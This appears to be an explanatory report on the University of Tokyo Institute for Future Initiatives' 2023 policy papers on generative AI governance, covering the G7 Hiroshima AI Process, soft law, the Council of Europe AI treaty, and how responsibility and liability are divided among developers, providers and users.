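# The University of Tokyo Institute for Future Initiatives' 2023 policy recommendations on generative AI

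## What did the institute publish on AI in 2023, and why then?

The Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI), a policy research institute at the University of Tokyo, published four papers in 2023 recommending how governments, companies and users should govern artificial intelligence. Japan held the presidency of the G7 that year, which gave it a large say over what the group of seven rich democracies discussed. Generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video in response to instructions, had reached ordinary users only months before.

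Of the four papers, *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (September 2023) is the most relevant to generative AI, although none has the term in its title. IFI wrote it for the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on generative AI, but its stated subject is AI based on machine learning, including generative AI. The next most relevant is *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (March 2023), which the September paper's drafters call the predecessor to theirs. It addresses the G7 summit and treats generative AI in a short addendum. The two October papers deal with the auditing of AI systems and with the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

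### The institute and its people

The university created IFI in April 2019 by merging two bodies, one for public policy and one for sustainability science. In its 2023 brochure, *Creating a Sustainable Future Society*, the institute describes its task as making policy recommendations and bringing researchers together with government, business and citizens. Most of the brochure concerns sustainable development. The AI Governance Project handles the institute's work on AI. It is part of the Technology Governance Policy Research Unit, which studies how to steer scientific research and its applications.

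The unit had already worked on AI before 2023. The Institute for Future Initiatives' publication list for 2020 includes a proposal for classifying medical AI systems by type and another for the Risk Chain Model, a method for identifying what could go wrong with a particular AI service and organising the countermeasures. The March paper draws on both proposals.

The Institute for Future Initiatives numbers its policy recommendations, and the four AI papers are Nos. 21, 23, 24 and 25. The gap at No. 22 is weak evidence of a fifth AI paper, since all the institute's units share the series, which also includes recommendations on conflict minerals and on university research administrators. The September paper refers to No. 21 but not to No. 22. The subject of No. 22 is unconfirmed.

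Arisa Ema, an associate professor at IFI and a visiting researcher at the national research institute RIKEN, is the person most closely tied to the work. She was rapporteur for the March and September papers, edited the first and helped draft the second. She has kept writing for the same audience, and is one of ten contributors to *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026), which asks the G7 to guarantee safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms.

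Both papers list Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor at IFI, among the people who gave feedback, but not as a drafter. He works on science and technology policy more broadly, and in 2024 he published a study in Japanese with Kishimoto and colleagues, *Rebuilding the Science and Technology Policy System to Address Social Problems* (translated title).

### Why 2023

The institute justified its timing by pointing to 2016, when Japan also chaired the G7 and proposed draft guidelines for AI research and development at a ministerial meeting in Takamatsu. In the March paper, IFI credits that draft with having "catalyzed international attention" to AI governance, and expects the 2023 summit to matter in a similar way. Japan's communications ministry gives much the same account. In the slides *Greetings from Hosting Government*, Nobuhisa Nishigata writes that Japan's 2016 presidency "initiated the G7 discussion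 on AI". He includes among the later landmarks the common vision for AI that the G7 adopted at Charlevoix in 2018, under Canada's presidency, and the AI principles that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. Nishigata had worked on those principles at the OECD, so he knew the history at first hand, but he and IFI both had reason to think well of Japan's part in it. The order of events fits their account but does not show how much the Takamatsu proposal influenced the OECD principles.

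The September paper lists three international bodies that Japan chaired in 2023: the G7, the OECD's committee on digital economy policy, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body for practical projects. Japan was also to host the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto that October. These roles made 2023 an especially good year for a university institute that wanted foreign governments to read its ideas.

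Like IFI, Keio University looked to the G7 summit of May 2023 for leadership on AI in its *Joint Recommendation on Policies for the Development and Use of AI*.

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April with AI governance already on the agenda, chiefly how different countries' frameworks could work together. According to Nishigata, they also discussed the emergence of generative AI and passed the subject up to the leaders. At Hiroshima in May, the leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 working group that would cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI and hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The leaders did not specify what the group should conclude, but suggested that it discuss governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation and other foreign manipulation of information,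 and responsible use.

That openness explains the September paper. In March no such process existed, so IFI could only address the summit as a whole. By summer, a working group with a short list of topics and a deadline needed material.

The Japanese government was also organising its domestic AI policy in the same weeks. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS, 2025), the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside advisers, and a tentative official summary of AI issues both date from May 2023. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo engineering professor who gave feedback on both IFI papers, says in the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) that Japan generally takes "a positive stance on the development and use of AI" while working on safety, which puts it between the promoters and the regulators.

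The table lists the papers alongside the official calendar. The exact publication dates come from the Institute for Future Initiatives, and the ministers' December endorsement comes from CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*.

| 2023 | G7 | IFI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | | Roundtable on the draft of the March paper |
| March | | March paper (No. 21), for the G7 summit |
| 29–30 April | Digital ministers meet in Takasaki and plan further talks on generative AI | |
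| May | Leaders meet in Hiroshima and order the Hiroshima AI Process | |
| 3 August | | Online feedback meeting on the draft of the September paper |
| 7 September | Ministers issue an interim statement on the Process | |
| 15 September | | September paper (No. 23), for the Hiroshima AI Process |
| 24 October | | Audit paper (No. 24) |
| 30 October | Leaders welcome guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | |
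| 31 October | | Treaty paper (No. 25) |
| 1 December | Ministers endorse the Process's overall framework | |

The September paper came out eight days after the ministers' interim statement and about six weeks before the leaders' texts. Negotiators had time to read it, but it was late to influence the outline. The treaty paper came out a day after the leaders' texts, but it mainly addressed a different negotiation, at the Council of Europe, where Japan was an observer.

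### The March paper

IFI opens the March paper by asking how the G7 can promote AI innovation that makes countries and the planet more sustainable and resilient while reducing the risks to people and society. It answers with two foundational recommendations and four actions.

The first foundation is shared values. Developers and users of AI should comply with the human rights and democratic values that underlie existing AI principles. IFI takes a list of recurring values, such as human dignity, transparency, accountability and privacy, from a 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. It adds that the G7 had already committed itself to democratic principles in a 2022 statement, so IFI is asking governments to stand by what they had signed.

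The second foundation is respect for context. AI is used in hospitals, farms, building sites, schools and disaster prevention, each with its own rules and habits, and IFI wants AI systems to fit the regulations, customs and culture of the place and field where they are used, "while ensuring commonality as much as possible". The two foundations can conflict, since a local custom may violate a right. IFI gives priority to human rights and democratic values, and respect for local systems has to stay within them. A harder case arises when two democracies both honour privacy, say, but weigh it differently against medical research. The March paper addresses this only with the phrase about commonality, and the September paper returns to the problem under the name of interoperability.

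Of the four actions, IFI develops the one on international standards furthest. Its starting point is technical. Nobody can fully guarantee in advance how an AI system will perform, and it is hard to verify afterwards why the system did what it did. Trust therefore has to come from greater openness in the organisations that use AI, and from common ways of assessing and managing risk. IFI proposes to get there in steps:

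- identify which organisations take part in governing AI in practice, including auditors, insurers and third-party investigators;
- set up a way for them to share good practice, and also accidents and near misses;
- reward those that share, by letting them earn evaluations and certificates;
- establish a system for investigating accidents;
- turn practices into international standards where the parties agree that a practice holds across contexts.

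The third step matters most, because a company that reports its own failures gives competitors and litigants information to use against it. IFI recognizes this disincentive and proposes certificates as a remedy, but it leaves open who would issue them and whether companies would value them enough to accept the embarrassment of reporting. In a footnote, IFI also reports some companies' objection that forced disclosure of source code could cause more serious security incidents.

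In its action on human-AI collaboration, IFI calls for research into how people and machines should divide work. It argues that people who depend completely on AI may find it difficult to make ethical decisions, and that a person can oversee a system only if its output is slow enough to follow. The right division will differ between fields and shift as the technology improves, so IFI asks for classifications that practitioners can consult and researchers can revise. Its example is the unit's own scheme for medical AI, which matches types of system to tasks instead of ranking systems by level.

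The remaining two actions, on literacy and discussion forums, are more familiar. IFI wants training for developers, executives responsible for AI in their organisations, and the public, with chances to reskill. It also asks the G7 to support existing forums that bring together governments, companies, researchers and citizens, such as the OECD's AI observatory and the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The G7 should also build a system to collect and keep evaluating what these forums learn.

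Governments would have had little to object to, because the recommended actions have no deadlines or budgets and most involve G7 support for work already under way. The exception is the accident-investigation system, which would be a new institution with a specific job.

#### The addendum on generative AI

The addendum lists the complaints of early 2023: disputed copyright in training data and generated content, wrong or inappropriate answers, misuse, loss of privacy, and leaks of confidential information. It also describes a longer-term risk that experts had pointed out to IFI, a cycle in which a generative model produces a large amount of data, later models learn from that data, and the biases and errors become more entrenched each time. IFI asks for more research on this cycle. Researchers soon named the most extreme form of this decay "model collapse."

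IFI also says it does not know whether the large companies and start-ups then releasing models would follow responsible AI principles, and that existing methods of assessing risk might not work for new capabilities. But it warns that overly restrictive regulation at an early stage could keep smaller companies out, leave the market to a few large ones, and hinder the free use of information in the public domain.

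The warning is plausible, since a large firm can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a start-up can. But IFI offers no evidence for it and does not consider the obvious remedy of scaling obligations to the developer's size. A market can also concentrate without regulation when its product is as expensive to build as a large AI model. The institute partly concedes this in its section on standards, where it expects well-made common rules to prevent monopoly by creating a level playing field. It seems to fear costly rules written early or by incumbents. It concludes that governments should discuss generative AI promptly and continually in existing forums.

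The addendum does not list loss of human control over AI as a risk. The Keio recommendation said that current generative AI carried no "supernatural dangers" such as a "revolt against humanity". In September the IFI drafters wrote that "the so-called AI threat" was used, especially overseas, to argue for precautionary regulation, and they replied with the same warning about barriers to entry.

### Who wrote them, and whom they asked

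The AI Governance Project based the March paper on the views of experts in Japan and abroad and incorporated discussion from the 6 March roundtable. IFI states that the paper also includes results of the project's joint research with companies and government officials. Funding came from a Toyota Foundation grant for a platform on AI ethics and governance and a Japanese public research grant on the international governance of new information technology and biotechnology. Judging by their numbers, both grants date from 2018. The research programme was years older than the generative AI boom, which may be why the paper covers generative AI in an addendum. The English text of the September paper has no funding statement.

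Four people drafted the September paper: Ema, Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University, Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN, and Naonori Kato of the Next Generation Fundamental Policy Research Institute. They sent the draft to experts in industry, academia and government, then took comments by email and at the online meeting of 3 August.

The March appendix names 35 people and the September one 31, counting Ema in both, and 19 people appear on both lists. University researchers make up more than half of each list. Most of the rest come from national research institutes, law firms and companies, including Fujitsu on both lists, Yahoo Japan in March, and KDDI and Microsoft's Japanese arm in September. Several people on the lists later worked on the G7 process or wrote about it. Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University, who is on both lists, co-wrote *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*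 (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), which examines the G7's code of conduct.

For its March paper, IFI had comments from the head of the OECD's AI unit, the chief executive of the Partnership on AI, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London, and Gregory Allen of CSIS. But everyone on the September paper's list has a Japanese affiliation, which is odd for a paper addressed to an international negotiation.

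That list omits some names because of what its compilers call "constraints related to time and organizational affiliations." Serving officials may be among those omitted, since the drafters consulted experts in government but neither appendix names anyone from a ministry. A group's absence from both lists therefore does not prove that IFI failed to consult it.

Still, neither list includes a trade union, a consumer association, or an organisation of patients, teachers or disabled people, though the September paper calls for public institutions to stabilise employment and protect the socially vulnerable. The most striking absence is the creative professions. A footnote in the paper reports that four organisations, including the Newspaper Publishers Association, had called for copyright protection measures in the development of generative AI, and that creators' groups had also spoken up. None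 of these organisations is among those thanked for feedback.

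## Did the institute want new laws for generative AI, and how should countries' rules fit together?

IFI did not call for a new law on generative AI. In the September paper, it proposes considering legislation once existing rules prove inadequate, and it asks countries to cooperate without making their rules the same. About six weeks later, the treaty paper discussed a binding convention that Japan was helping to negotiate, which was in tension with both preferences.

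### The risks, and where to discuss them

The Institute for Future Initiatives lists largely the same risks in the September paper as in the March addendum, but now separates those that arise from AI technology from older ones that AI may make worse. It attributes opaque systems, biases from training data and wrong or inappropriate output to the technology, and treats misuse, loss of privacy, leaks and poor security as older problems.

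The distinction matters to legislators because existing laws often address the older risks. Japan was reviewing its copyright and personal information laws when the paper came out, and IFI asks for prompt attention to intellectual property. It is less clear which law should apply to AI systems whose workings nobody can explain.

The paper's first recommendation is to set up forums where experts, organisations and citizens can keep discussing these risks across borders. IFI does not say who should convene the forums or how their conclusions would reach a ministry or parliament. It names several bodies that were already holding such discussions, including UNESCO and the OECD, and wants the Hiroshima AI Process to draw on them. Governments would have to do little under this recommendation alone, but IFI also wants any decision to legislate to rest on discussions of this kind, which gives participants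 some influence over whether a law follows.

### When a new law is justified

To judge whether new law is needed, IFI first looks at what AI changes. If a clinic uses a language model to draft letters that a doctor then checks and signs, it provides the same service as before, only faster. IFI says regulators can usually cover the risks in such cases by interpreting or extending existing rules.

A company offering patients a chatbot that suggests diagnoses without a doctor might not be able to tell whether Japan's Medical Practitioners Act applies, and might drop the product as a result. IFI recommends that society respond when unclear law holds back a new service, or when a new kind of system works without human intervention. The response can include pilot testing to assess the service in advance.

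IFI would consider legislation after that, depending on how large and frequent the risks are and what effects they have. If a government legislates, IFI wants it to keep reviewing the law as the technology changes. The executive summary also lists protecting vulnerable people as a possible reason for legislating, but this reason does not appear in the fuller account of the test.

IFI is open to some new laws, since it counts legal uncertainty as a reason to act. A statute that settles what a company may do can help the company as much as restrain it. But the test has no thresholds, so two governments could apply it to the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions. It also fits generative AI awkwardly because it looks at services one by one. The clinic's letters and the diagnostic chatbot may run on the same model, and the test could easily miss a flaw in that model that could affect thousands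 of services at once.

### Rules without statutes

IFI is relaxed about legislation because it thinks many other things constrain companies. It calls these constraints "disciplines", a translation of the Japanese *kiritsu*, and sorts them by who sets them and whether the state enforces them. The scheme comes from Tomohiro Fujita's work on soft law, which covers guidelines, standards and codes that shape conduct but aren't legally enforceable. IFI mostly lists categories without examples, so the table adds one to each.

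| Who sets the discipline | The state enforces it | The state does not enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislation and some guidelines, e.g. the law on personal information | Other guidelines and administrative guidance, e.g. the economy ministry's guidelines on AI governance |
| Industry | Standards that a law makes compulsory, e.g. an electrical safety standard written into a regulation | Industry standards and company policies, e.g. a firm's rules for staff who use chatbots |
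| Others, such as civil groups and academics | Customary law, e.g. a trade custom that a court applies in a dispute | Markets, investment, norms and reputation, e.g. customers leaving a service after a scandal on social media |

IFI argues that disciplines without state enforcement can be more efficient for a technology that changes quickly and crosses borders. It adds that this often depends on people knowing enough about AI to judge what they are offered. IFI does not discuss another limit, which is that reputation and market pressure work through customers who can take their business elsewhere. Many people affected by AI, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software, are not customers.

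IFI says in a footnote that government guidelines strongly influence Japanese businesses even when nobody can enforce them. Much of the case for soft law in Japan depends on that influence. But IFI was writing for the whole G7, and it gives no evidence that companies elsewhere would respond the same way.

### How different rules can work together

The second recommendation is interoperability between frameworks, which means that countries keep different AI rules but can compare them and pursue shared aims. IFI took the term from the G7's texts of April and May 2023. It distinguishes interoperability from technical standards, which give organisations common terms and methods. The international standards committee for AI had published 20 such standards and was discussing 31 more.

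Interoperability also differs from mutual recognition and from an adequacy decision. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's approval in place of its own. In an adequacy decision, the European Union finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there. Japan set up an administrative body that satisfied the EU to obtain such a decision, according to *International Collaboration in AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023). Interoperability should demand less, since each country keeps its own institutions.

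For example, two countries might have different rules for recruitment software. Country A's statute requires sellers to test the software for bias, keep records and register with a regulator. Country B has only a guideline, which recommends the tests and records. A company in B has followed the guideline and now wants to sell in A. If the two governments have published an item-by-item comparison of their rules, the company can see that it has probably met most of A's requirements but still needs to register. A shared technical standard would also help, because both countries would measure bias in the same way, but the company could skip A's procedure only if the countries had mutual recognition.

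The OECD had started a comparison of this kind, covering several sets of standards, the EU's AI Act, and the Council of Europe's risk assessment method. Such a comparison could save companies from duplicating work, but it would not remove conflicts between laws. IFI concedes in another footnote that an AI system developed and used across several countries will have to comply with some country's law.

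This also gives IFI an answer to the problem it left open in March of how to handle two democracies that both value privacy but weigh it differently against medical research. Each country keeps its own balance, and companies adapt to each market. IFI does not explain how to distinguish a country that reaches the common aim by other means from one whose rules are just weak. Its call for "mutual respect" would make it awkward for one G7 government to raise that question with another.

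### The argument against precaution

The precautionary principle allows regulators to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, if the possible harm is serious enough. In objecting to it, IFI repeats its March warning that overly strict rules could shut companies out. The warning is hard to disagree with as worded, because overly strict rules are too strict by definition. People disagree about which rules are too strict, and IFI does not name any.

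A better argument for waiting is that early rules go out of date. The Council of Europe's January 2023 draft AI convention did not mention generative AI, according to Ema and colleagues. By July, negotiators had rewritten the definition of AI to include systems that generate text, sound and images. A national statute drafted in 2022 could easily have had the same gap.

But waiting works best when harms are visible and reversible, as many wrong answers from chatbots are, because regulators can learn from them. Job losses are painful, but governments can track them and respond. A catastrophe may be irreversible. IFI responds to fears of both unemployment and an AI threat with its warning about barriers to entry. Under its own test, the size of a risk can justify legislation, which seems to favour early action against a rare but enormous harm. IFI does not draw that conclusion, though it does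 recommend one form of precaution, pilot testing before some services go into general use.

The September paper contains very little on severe risks. One sentence calls for G7 cooperation to prepare for "new risks and potential harm to humanity and the environment", and a footnote mentions systems that stop in an emergency. IFI does not discuss models that could help people build weapons, or models that their developers might fail to control.

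The joint recommendation from Keio University, dated 27 April 2023, is more explicit. David Farber of Keio and Shumpei Kumon of Tama University wrote it in a personal capacity. They thought the generative AI of the day posed no such danger, but they saw a nonzero chance that autonomous AI able to compete with or surpass humans would appear around 2045. They did not want to ban its development, but they objected to developing it before society was "more than adequately prepared".

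Their policy was otherwise close to IFI's. Farber and Kumon would regulate only where someone had confirmed clear damage or harm, and would use existing law as far as possible. That rule is hard to reconcile with their own worry about superintelligence, since by the time anyone confirmed harm from it, it might be too late to regulate. Their proposal for mandatory disclosure partly addresses this problem. AI developers would report regularly on the state and prospects of their technology, much as listed companies report to investors, under standards that governments and international organisations would set. Governments would then have some warning without having restricted anything. IFI asks developers to share information with the businesses that build on their models, and more loosely with the public, but it doesn't propose compulsory reporting. Such a system would have fitted IFI's preference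 for light rules, and leaving it out is the clearest weakness in the paper's treatment of uncertain risks.

Later events partly support both sides. In June 2026 the Japanese government published a draft revision of its basic plan for AI, about six months after drawing up the original. The draft, written with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, highlights the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI, as reported in the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The quick revision is the kind of agility that IFI recommended. But the September paper covers this risk with the words "misuse" and "security", and governments had to hurry to catch up with it.

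### A binding treaty for a country of guidelines

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. The planned treaty was a framework convention, which binds countries to objectives but largely lets each country decide how to meet them, as the United Nations climate convention does.

Ema and colleagues, a group of six that included three drafters of the September paper, welcomed that design, which is close to interoperability. They urged Japan, as chair of the Hiroshima AI Process, to use the convention to spread rules based on values that the G7 countries share. So the IFI group's concern was whether Japan could comply with binding international law, not such law in itself.

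Japan had governed AI across sectors mainly through guidelines, with few statutes. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which negotiators were using from July, repeatedly refers to "domestic law" and the "domestic legal framework". Ema and colleagues could not tell whether the two phrases meant different things, or whether a guideline would count as either.

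The greatest difficulty was the word "already" in the draft convention. The draft allowed exceptions to principles such as transparency, for purposes including national security, public safety and health, only where domestic law and international obligations "already" permitted them. Suppose a health ministry wanted to trace infections with an AI system and could not meet the transparency principle. The ministry could claim the exception if a statute authorised the system, but might not be able to if only a guideline did. Passing a statute later might not help either, if "already" referred to the day the convention took effect. Japan might therefore have had to legislate quickly or lose exceptions that a country with many AI statutes could have kept.

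Ema and colleagues advised Japan to seek wording that included guidelines and, if necessary, to argue for deleting "already". This was sensible advice for a government that rarely legislates on AI, but it had a drawback that they do not consider. A parliament has to debate a statute in public, whereas a ministry can often write a guideline itself, so counting guidelines would let officials authorise their own exceptions. Civil society groups wanted narrower exceptions. In September 2023, they asked negotiators to leave national security out of the text or to allow only restrictions that were clearly established by law, necessary and proportionate, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that campaigned on the treaty.

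### The three requests and the final text

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the convention in May 2024. The treaty paper had asked the Japanese government to clarify the treaty's scope, negotiate actively, develop methods of risk assessment, and plan for oversight.

The main uncertainty about the convention's scope was how far it would cover private companies. An early draft had covered them explicitly, while the July draft left much to each country's interpretation. According to Japan's foreign ministry's April 2025 summary, the final text applies to public bodies and to private ones acting for them. For other private activity, each country either applies the convention's provisions or takes "other appropriate measures", and declares which it has chosen. The July draft had listed national defence only among the exceptions to the principles, which left Ema and colleagues unsure how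 far the exemption reached. The final convention excludes national defence entirely.

The convention also broadly exempts national security. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, according to the Council of Europe's adoption statement, which CAIDP reproduces. Neither that statement nor the ministry's summary makes the exemption depend on what domestic law already permits, so the dispute over "already" seems no longer to matter, at least for defence and security.

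This flexibility made the treaty easier for Japan to sign but also weakened it. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, reviewed the negotiating documents and concluded that the drafting had lowered the protection the convention offers. Other observer states had also argued for a text that many countries could join, so the treaty's flexibility is poor evidence of Japan's influence, let alone IFI's.

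The request on risk assessment was mostly about work Japan itself needed to do. The July draft required countries to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but didn't prescribe a method. The negotiating committee was developing a voluntary method called HUDERIA. An assessor first checks whether a particular use of AI endangers human rights. If it does, the assessor identifies the people with a stake in it, involves them in a further assessment and takes steps to reduce the harm. The process repeats until the system goes out of use.

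Ema and colleagues wanted a Japanese method that organisations could realistically use and that was consistent with both the convention and the government's draft guidelines for AI businesses. They had reason to include companies even if the convention covered only the public sector, because Japanese courts might consult it when interpreting domestic law in private disputes. According to the ministry's summary, the final text requires countries to "adopt or maintain" measures suited to the level of risk, so a country could rely on measures it already has. Countries must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, which a guideline on good business practice would not normally settle.

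The oversight provisions changed least between the draft and the final text. The July draft required an independent and impartial "oversight mechanism" with adequate powers, expertise and resources. Ema and colleagues noticed that this was looser than the EU's data protection law, which requires independent supervisory authorities. They said Japan could create a new commission, or give the job to an existing agency and let the courts hear appeals. They pressed the government to choose early, to train more AI specialists and to appoint people who would stay long enough for foreign counterparts to get to know them. The adopted convention still lets countries either establish a mechanism or designate one, so Japan can still do either.

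Japan and Canada both signed the convention in Paris on 11 February 2025 (Council of Europe, 2025). Japan had not ratified it by October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still needed.

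Countries have declared different approaches to private companies under the treaty. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, as Ema and colleagues had foreseen in 2023. The database lists no declaration by Japan. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer international cooperation on AI safety at a summit in France in November 2026 but did not sign the summit's closing document.

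## Who should be responsible for what, and who should check?

IFI wants everyone who helps to build, sell or use an AI service to explain which disciplines they follow and to be accountable for the consequences. The September paper's third recommendation sets out what duties each party has and to whom, but leaves the most important ones too vague to enforce. The audit paper, published a month later, discusses how auditors might check AI systems and the organisations behind them, but does not recommend making audits compulsory.

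### Eight parties and their duties

The Institute for Future Initiatives points out that makers of other large engineering systems also have to divide responsibility along a supply chain, and that existing law has been able to handle this. AI may still need new measures, because nobody can fully inspect how some models reach their results. The institute sorts the parties into eight groups, adapting a classification from the communications ministry to cover generative AI.

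| Party | Who they are | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds an algorithm or model | To trainers and providers: share information, and filter inappropriate inputs and outputs |
| Trainer | Trains an existing model on more data, for example by fine-tuning it | To data providers: pay properly, and respect copyright and personal data. To providers: share information |
| Data provider | Supplies datasets | To developers and trainers: assure the quality of the data |
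| Provider | Puts an AI system or service on the market | To users: share information, explain the right conditions for use, announce updates |
| Organisational user | Builds a provider's system into its own service, for its members or others | To individual users: share information, set guidelines, respond to problems. To society: use the system properly |
| Individual user | Uses the system in the end, at work or privately | To society: use the system properly |
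| Society | People and organisations that other people's use of AI may affect | None listed, though IFI expects feedback and monitoring |
| Public institutions | National and local bodies that make and carry out policy | To society: watch the market, maintain a safety net, design institutions, improve AI literacy, align rules internationally |

IFI offers these duties as examples, so it may recognize others that it did not list. Still, it is hard to excuse giving trainers a duty to pay for data but not developers. IFI distinguishes in a footnote between data providers and the sources that developers collect by crawling the web, so a newspaper whose articles were crawled for a base model is owed nothing under the scheme. Yet IFI says in another footnote that people who create data do not get a proper share of the value that generative AI produces from it.

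### A wrong answer about a benefit

The following case is invented to show how the duties work. A start-up licenses a language model from a large developer and fine-tunes it on a publisher's archive of local news. A vendor sells the result as a chatbot, and a city puts the chatbot on its website. A resident asks for the application deadline for a childcare benefit. The chatbot gives the previous year's deadline, which it picked up from the archive, so she applies too late.

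The publisher owed the start-up good-quality data, but the article was correct when it came out, so it's debatable whether the publisher failed. The start-up had to pay the publisher and respect its copyright, and it should have told the vendor the archive's end date. The developer should have told both companies about known weaknesses, such as a tendency to state dates too confidently. Its duty to filter would hardly have helped, because a deadline doesn't look inappropriate.

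The vendor should have explained that the chatbot was unsuitable for questions about deadlines unless someone connected it to the current rules. The city should have passed that warning on to residents, drawn up guidelines and arranged for someone to correct mistakes. The resident only had to use the chatbot properly, and asking a city's chatbot about a city benefit is clearly proper use.

If the vendor knew about the old archive and didn't mention it, the vendor is fairly clearly to blame. But if each company warned the next that answers "may be inaccurate", each could argue that it had done its duty, and the resident would still have lost money.

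The city is both an organisational user and a public institution, and IFI's rule is that a body with several roles must meet the duties of all of them. So the city has to deal with the chatbot's error, protect vulnerable residents, and watch a market in which it is a customer. The quickest remedy would be to accept the late application, if the benefit rules allow it. Investigating the failure is more awkward, because the city may discover that its own staff ignored the vendor's warning. IFI doesn't consider that these duties might conflict, or who should check a public body in this position.

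### How much disclosure is reasonable?

Four of the duties IFI lists require sharing information, but only "to a reasonable extent", which IFI does not define. IFI had a reason to be careful, since it wanted transparency to be consistent with international trade rules against forcing companies to hand over source code. But a company can disclose a great deal about a model's limits without publishing any code.

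The Japanese original, the Institute for Future Initiatives' *AI の責任ある展開に向けて* (2023), is a little more demanding because it calls for sharing problems as well as information. This suggests that the start-up should report a known fault even if the vendor never asks.

The *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), shows how IFI could have been more precise. It suggests how existing law might apply when AI causes harm. It too expects explanations only within a reasonable scope, but it lists what to weigh: the nature and degree of the risk, how much more the supplier knows than the user, and what kind of user is involved. These factors don't set a threshold either, but a judge could apply them. Under that approach, the vendor in the example would probably need a plain warning next to the chatbot's answers, because residents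 know far less than the vendor and may lose money they depend on.

Ema sat on the study group behind METI's guidance, according to METI's minutes of a January meeting, *第４回 AI 利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2026). The guidance is therefore not an independent assessment of IFI's approach. It also doesn't resolve the example, because the group did not discuss cases in which the developer, provider and business user are all separate.

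### Are users responsible or not?

In the English version, IFI advocates "not imposing responsibility upon users", but also gives users duties of proper use. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the translation. The Japanese verb, *oshitsukeru*, means to push something onto someone. IFI objects to companies shifting their own responsibility onto users, but users can still have some of their own.

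Under IFI's scheme, users owe a duty of proper use to society, not to the provider. In the example, the vendor therefore could not use the scheme to argue that the resident had failed in a duty to double-check its product.

IFI accepts that people can judge an AI service only if its provider gives them the necessary information, but it does not make the duty of proper use depend on receiving that information. It should have, because a person who shares a convincing fake video may have no way of knowing that it is fake. The Japanese text does allow for users who cause harm without realising it, but the English version leaves this out.

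### Paying for the damage

IFI relies mainly on contracts to divide responsibility between businesses. It wants these contracts to allow for the difficulty of guaranteeing an AI system's performance, which depends on the data, and to settle who owns the training data and the model. IFI supplements contracts with public commitments, such as those that seven American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

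IFI asks public institutions to monitor the market for fairness, because contracts work badly when one side can dictate the terms. Its typical case is a start-up that develops or trains a model for a large corporation. With generative AI, the large company is often the developer instead. The start-up in the example has a powerful supplier and perhaps a powerful customer, so it may have to accept the developer's refusal of liability while promising the vendor that the chatbot works.

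For services sold to consumers, IFI gives providers most of the responsibility. It says they should build in protection against misuse, add safety mechanisms outside the AI model, write internal policies and train their staff. They should also keep records of the data, training methods and human monitoring so that they can find the cause of an accident. Users who suffer or cause harm should quickly report it to whoever handles compensation and support.

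Providers or insurers can pay compensation, but insurers need a rough estimate of how likely an accident is. Where nobody can make one, IFI suggests trials to learn about the risk, support for accident investigations and possibly a public committee of experts. It also suggests funds for victims where an AI service is very useful but certain to harm some people. The English summary recommends considering compensation schemes when accountability is unclear.

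The case for such funds is stronger than IFI suggests. METI notes that Japan's product liability law covers only movable goods, so it does not apply to software on its own. Victims generally have to prove both that the company was negligent and that the negligence caused their loss, and the company usually holds the evidence of negligence. METI gives the example of a factory that should have used an inspection system with 90% accuracy but used one with 70%, which then missed a foreign object. Out of 100 foreign objects, the worse system would miss 30 and the better one 10. If the better system caught everything the worse one caught, it would have spared 20 of the 30 victims. No victim could easily prove they were among those 20, but a fund could pay all 30.

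Japanese courts have occasionally awarded damages in proportion to probability, as in some cases of Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning. METI expects this approach to have limited use for AI.

IFI leaves open who would pay into a fund. If providers had to contribute more when their systems caused more harm, they would keep some incentive to improve those systems. A taxpayer-financed fund would compensate victims just as well but remove much of that incentive.

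A separate reason to investigate accidents is to let others learn from them. METI's study group worried that companies would rather pay than disclose evidence, which would prevent this. An investigator with a right to see the records would help, but IFI does not propose such powers in its September paper.

### What would an auditor examine?

The September paper mentions audits only in a footnote, as a way to check that contracts are fair. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) covers them at length. Three of its six authors worked for Deloitte, and staff from the other three Big Four accountancy firms gave advice. These firms would profit if AI audits became common, but the paper does not demand that audits be compulsory. The firms' involvement probably helped on practical matters such as fees and liability.

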